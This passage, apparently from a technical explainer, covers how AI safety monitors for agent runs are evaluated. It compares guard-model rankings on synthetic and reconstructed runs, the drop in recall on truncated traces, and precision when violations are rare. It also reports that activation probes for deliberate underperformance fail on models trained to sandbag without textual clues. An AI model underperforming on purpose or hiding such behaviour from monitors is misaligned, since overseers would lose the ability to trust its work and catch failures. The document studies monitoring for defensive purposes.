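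The rankings changed too. On a synthetic subset with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, Kimi-K2.5 had the best overall score and GPT-5.5 came sixth. On the reconstructed runs, GPT-5.5 was first, with the guard model ShieldAgent almost level. The rank correlation across all twelve models was about 0.5 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Among the seven general-purpose models, it was −0.2. So the synthetic runs were useful for identifying the weakest guards, but not for choosing among the better models.

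Wang and colleagues caution against relying heavily on the new ranking because 60 runs are too few for a stable order. GPT-5.5 judged 47 of them correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy between 66% and 87%. The researchers also rewrote the reconstructed runs to remove confidential details, so they aren't raw logs. The two sets differ in subject too, with banking and travel among the synthetic scenarios. The synthetic set may also be unusually clear-cut, whereas a deployed monitor has to judge unclear runs as well. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate runs, and the researchers excluded all 331 on which the annotators disagreed.

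Scores on complete runs also didn't predict how well the models would do during a run. When Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe run right after its first risky action, GPT-5.5's recall fell from 86% to 45%, and the other general-purpose models did worse. A tester should therefore score a live monitor on the beginnings of traces.

A monitor trained on examples may depend on clues the generator left in them. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect, among other things, deliberate underperformance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.89 on the usual test data but only 0.51 on models trained to underperform without revealing it in their text. A language model that labels propositions for a monitor automaton can pick up such clues, though the automaton itself can't.

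### When violations are rare

Even a good monitor's precision drops when violations are rare. A monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has 95% precision on a test set with equal numbers of violating and satisfying traces. Among 10,000 real runs with 100 violations, the same monitor raises 95 justified alarms and 495 false ones, so its precision is about 16%.

At that rate, if false alarms increased as they do in the table, most monitors would be unusable. But the increase would be easy to notice, because the tester only has to label a sample of the alarms.

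Missed violations are much harder to find. In this example, 5 of them are among 9,410 runs without an alarm. A tester who labels 200 of those runs at random has a 90% chance of finding none. Finding none shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.5% of the runs without an alarm are violations. There could be about 140 missed violations, and recall could be as low as 40%.

A tester can find more violations by picking runs that look dangerous. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors for driving models, adds a hand-picked challenge set because its ordinary sample contained few unsafe trajectories. Such a set can be used to measure recall for each type of violation, but each type's share of all violations has to be estimated from a random sample. Such cases are also harder to label. Annotators agreed on whether a car's path matched the model's stated reasoning in all 10 ordinary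 cases that more than one of them labelled, but in only 14 of 18 hand-picked ones. The 10 ordinary cases are still weak evidence of high agreement, since the true rate could be as low as about 72%.
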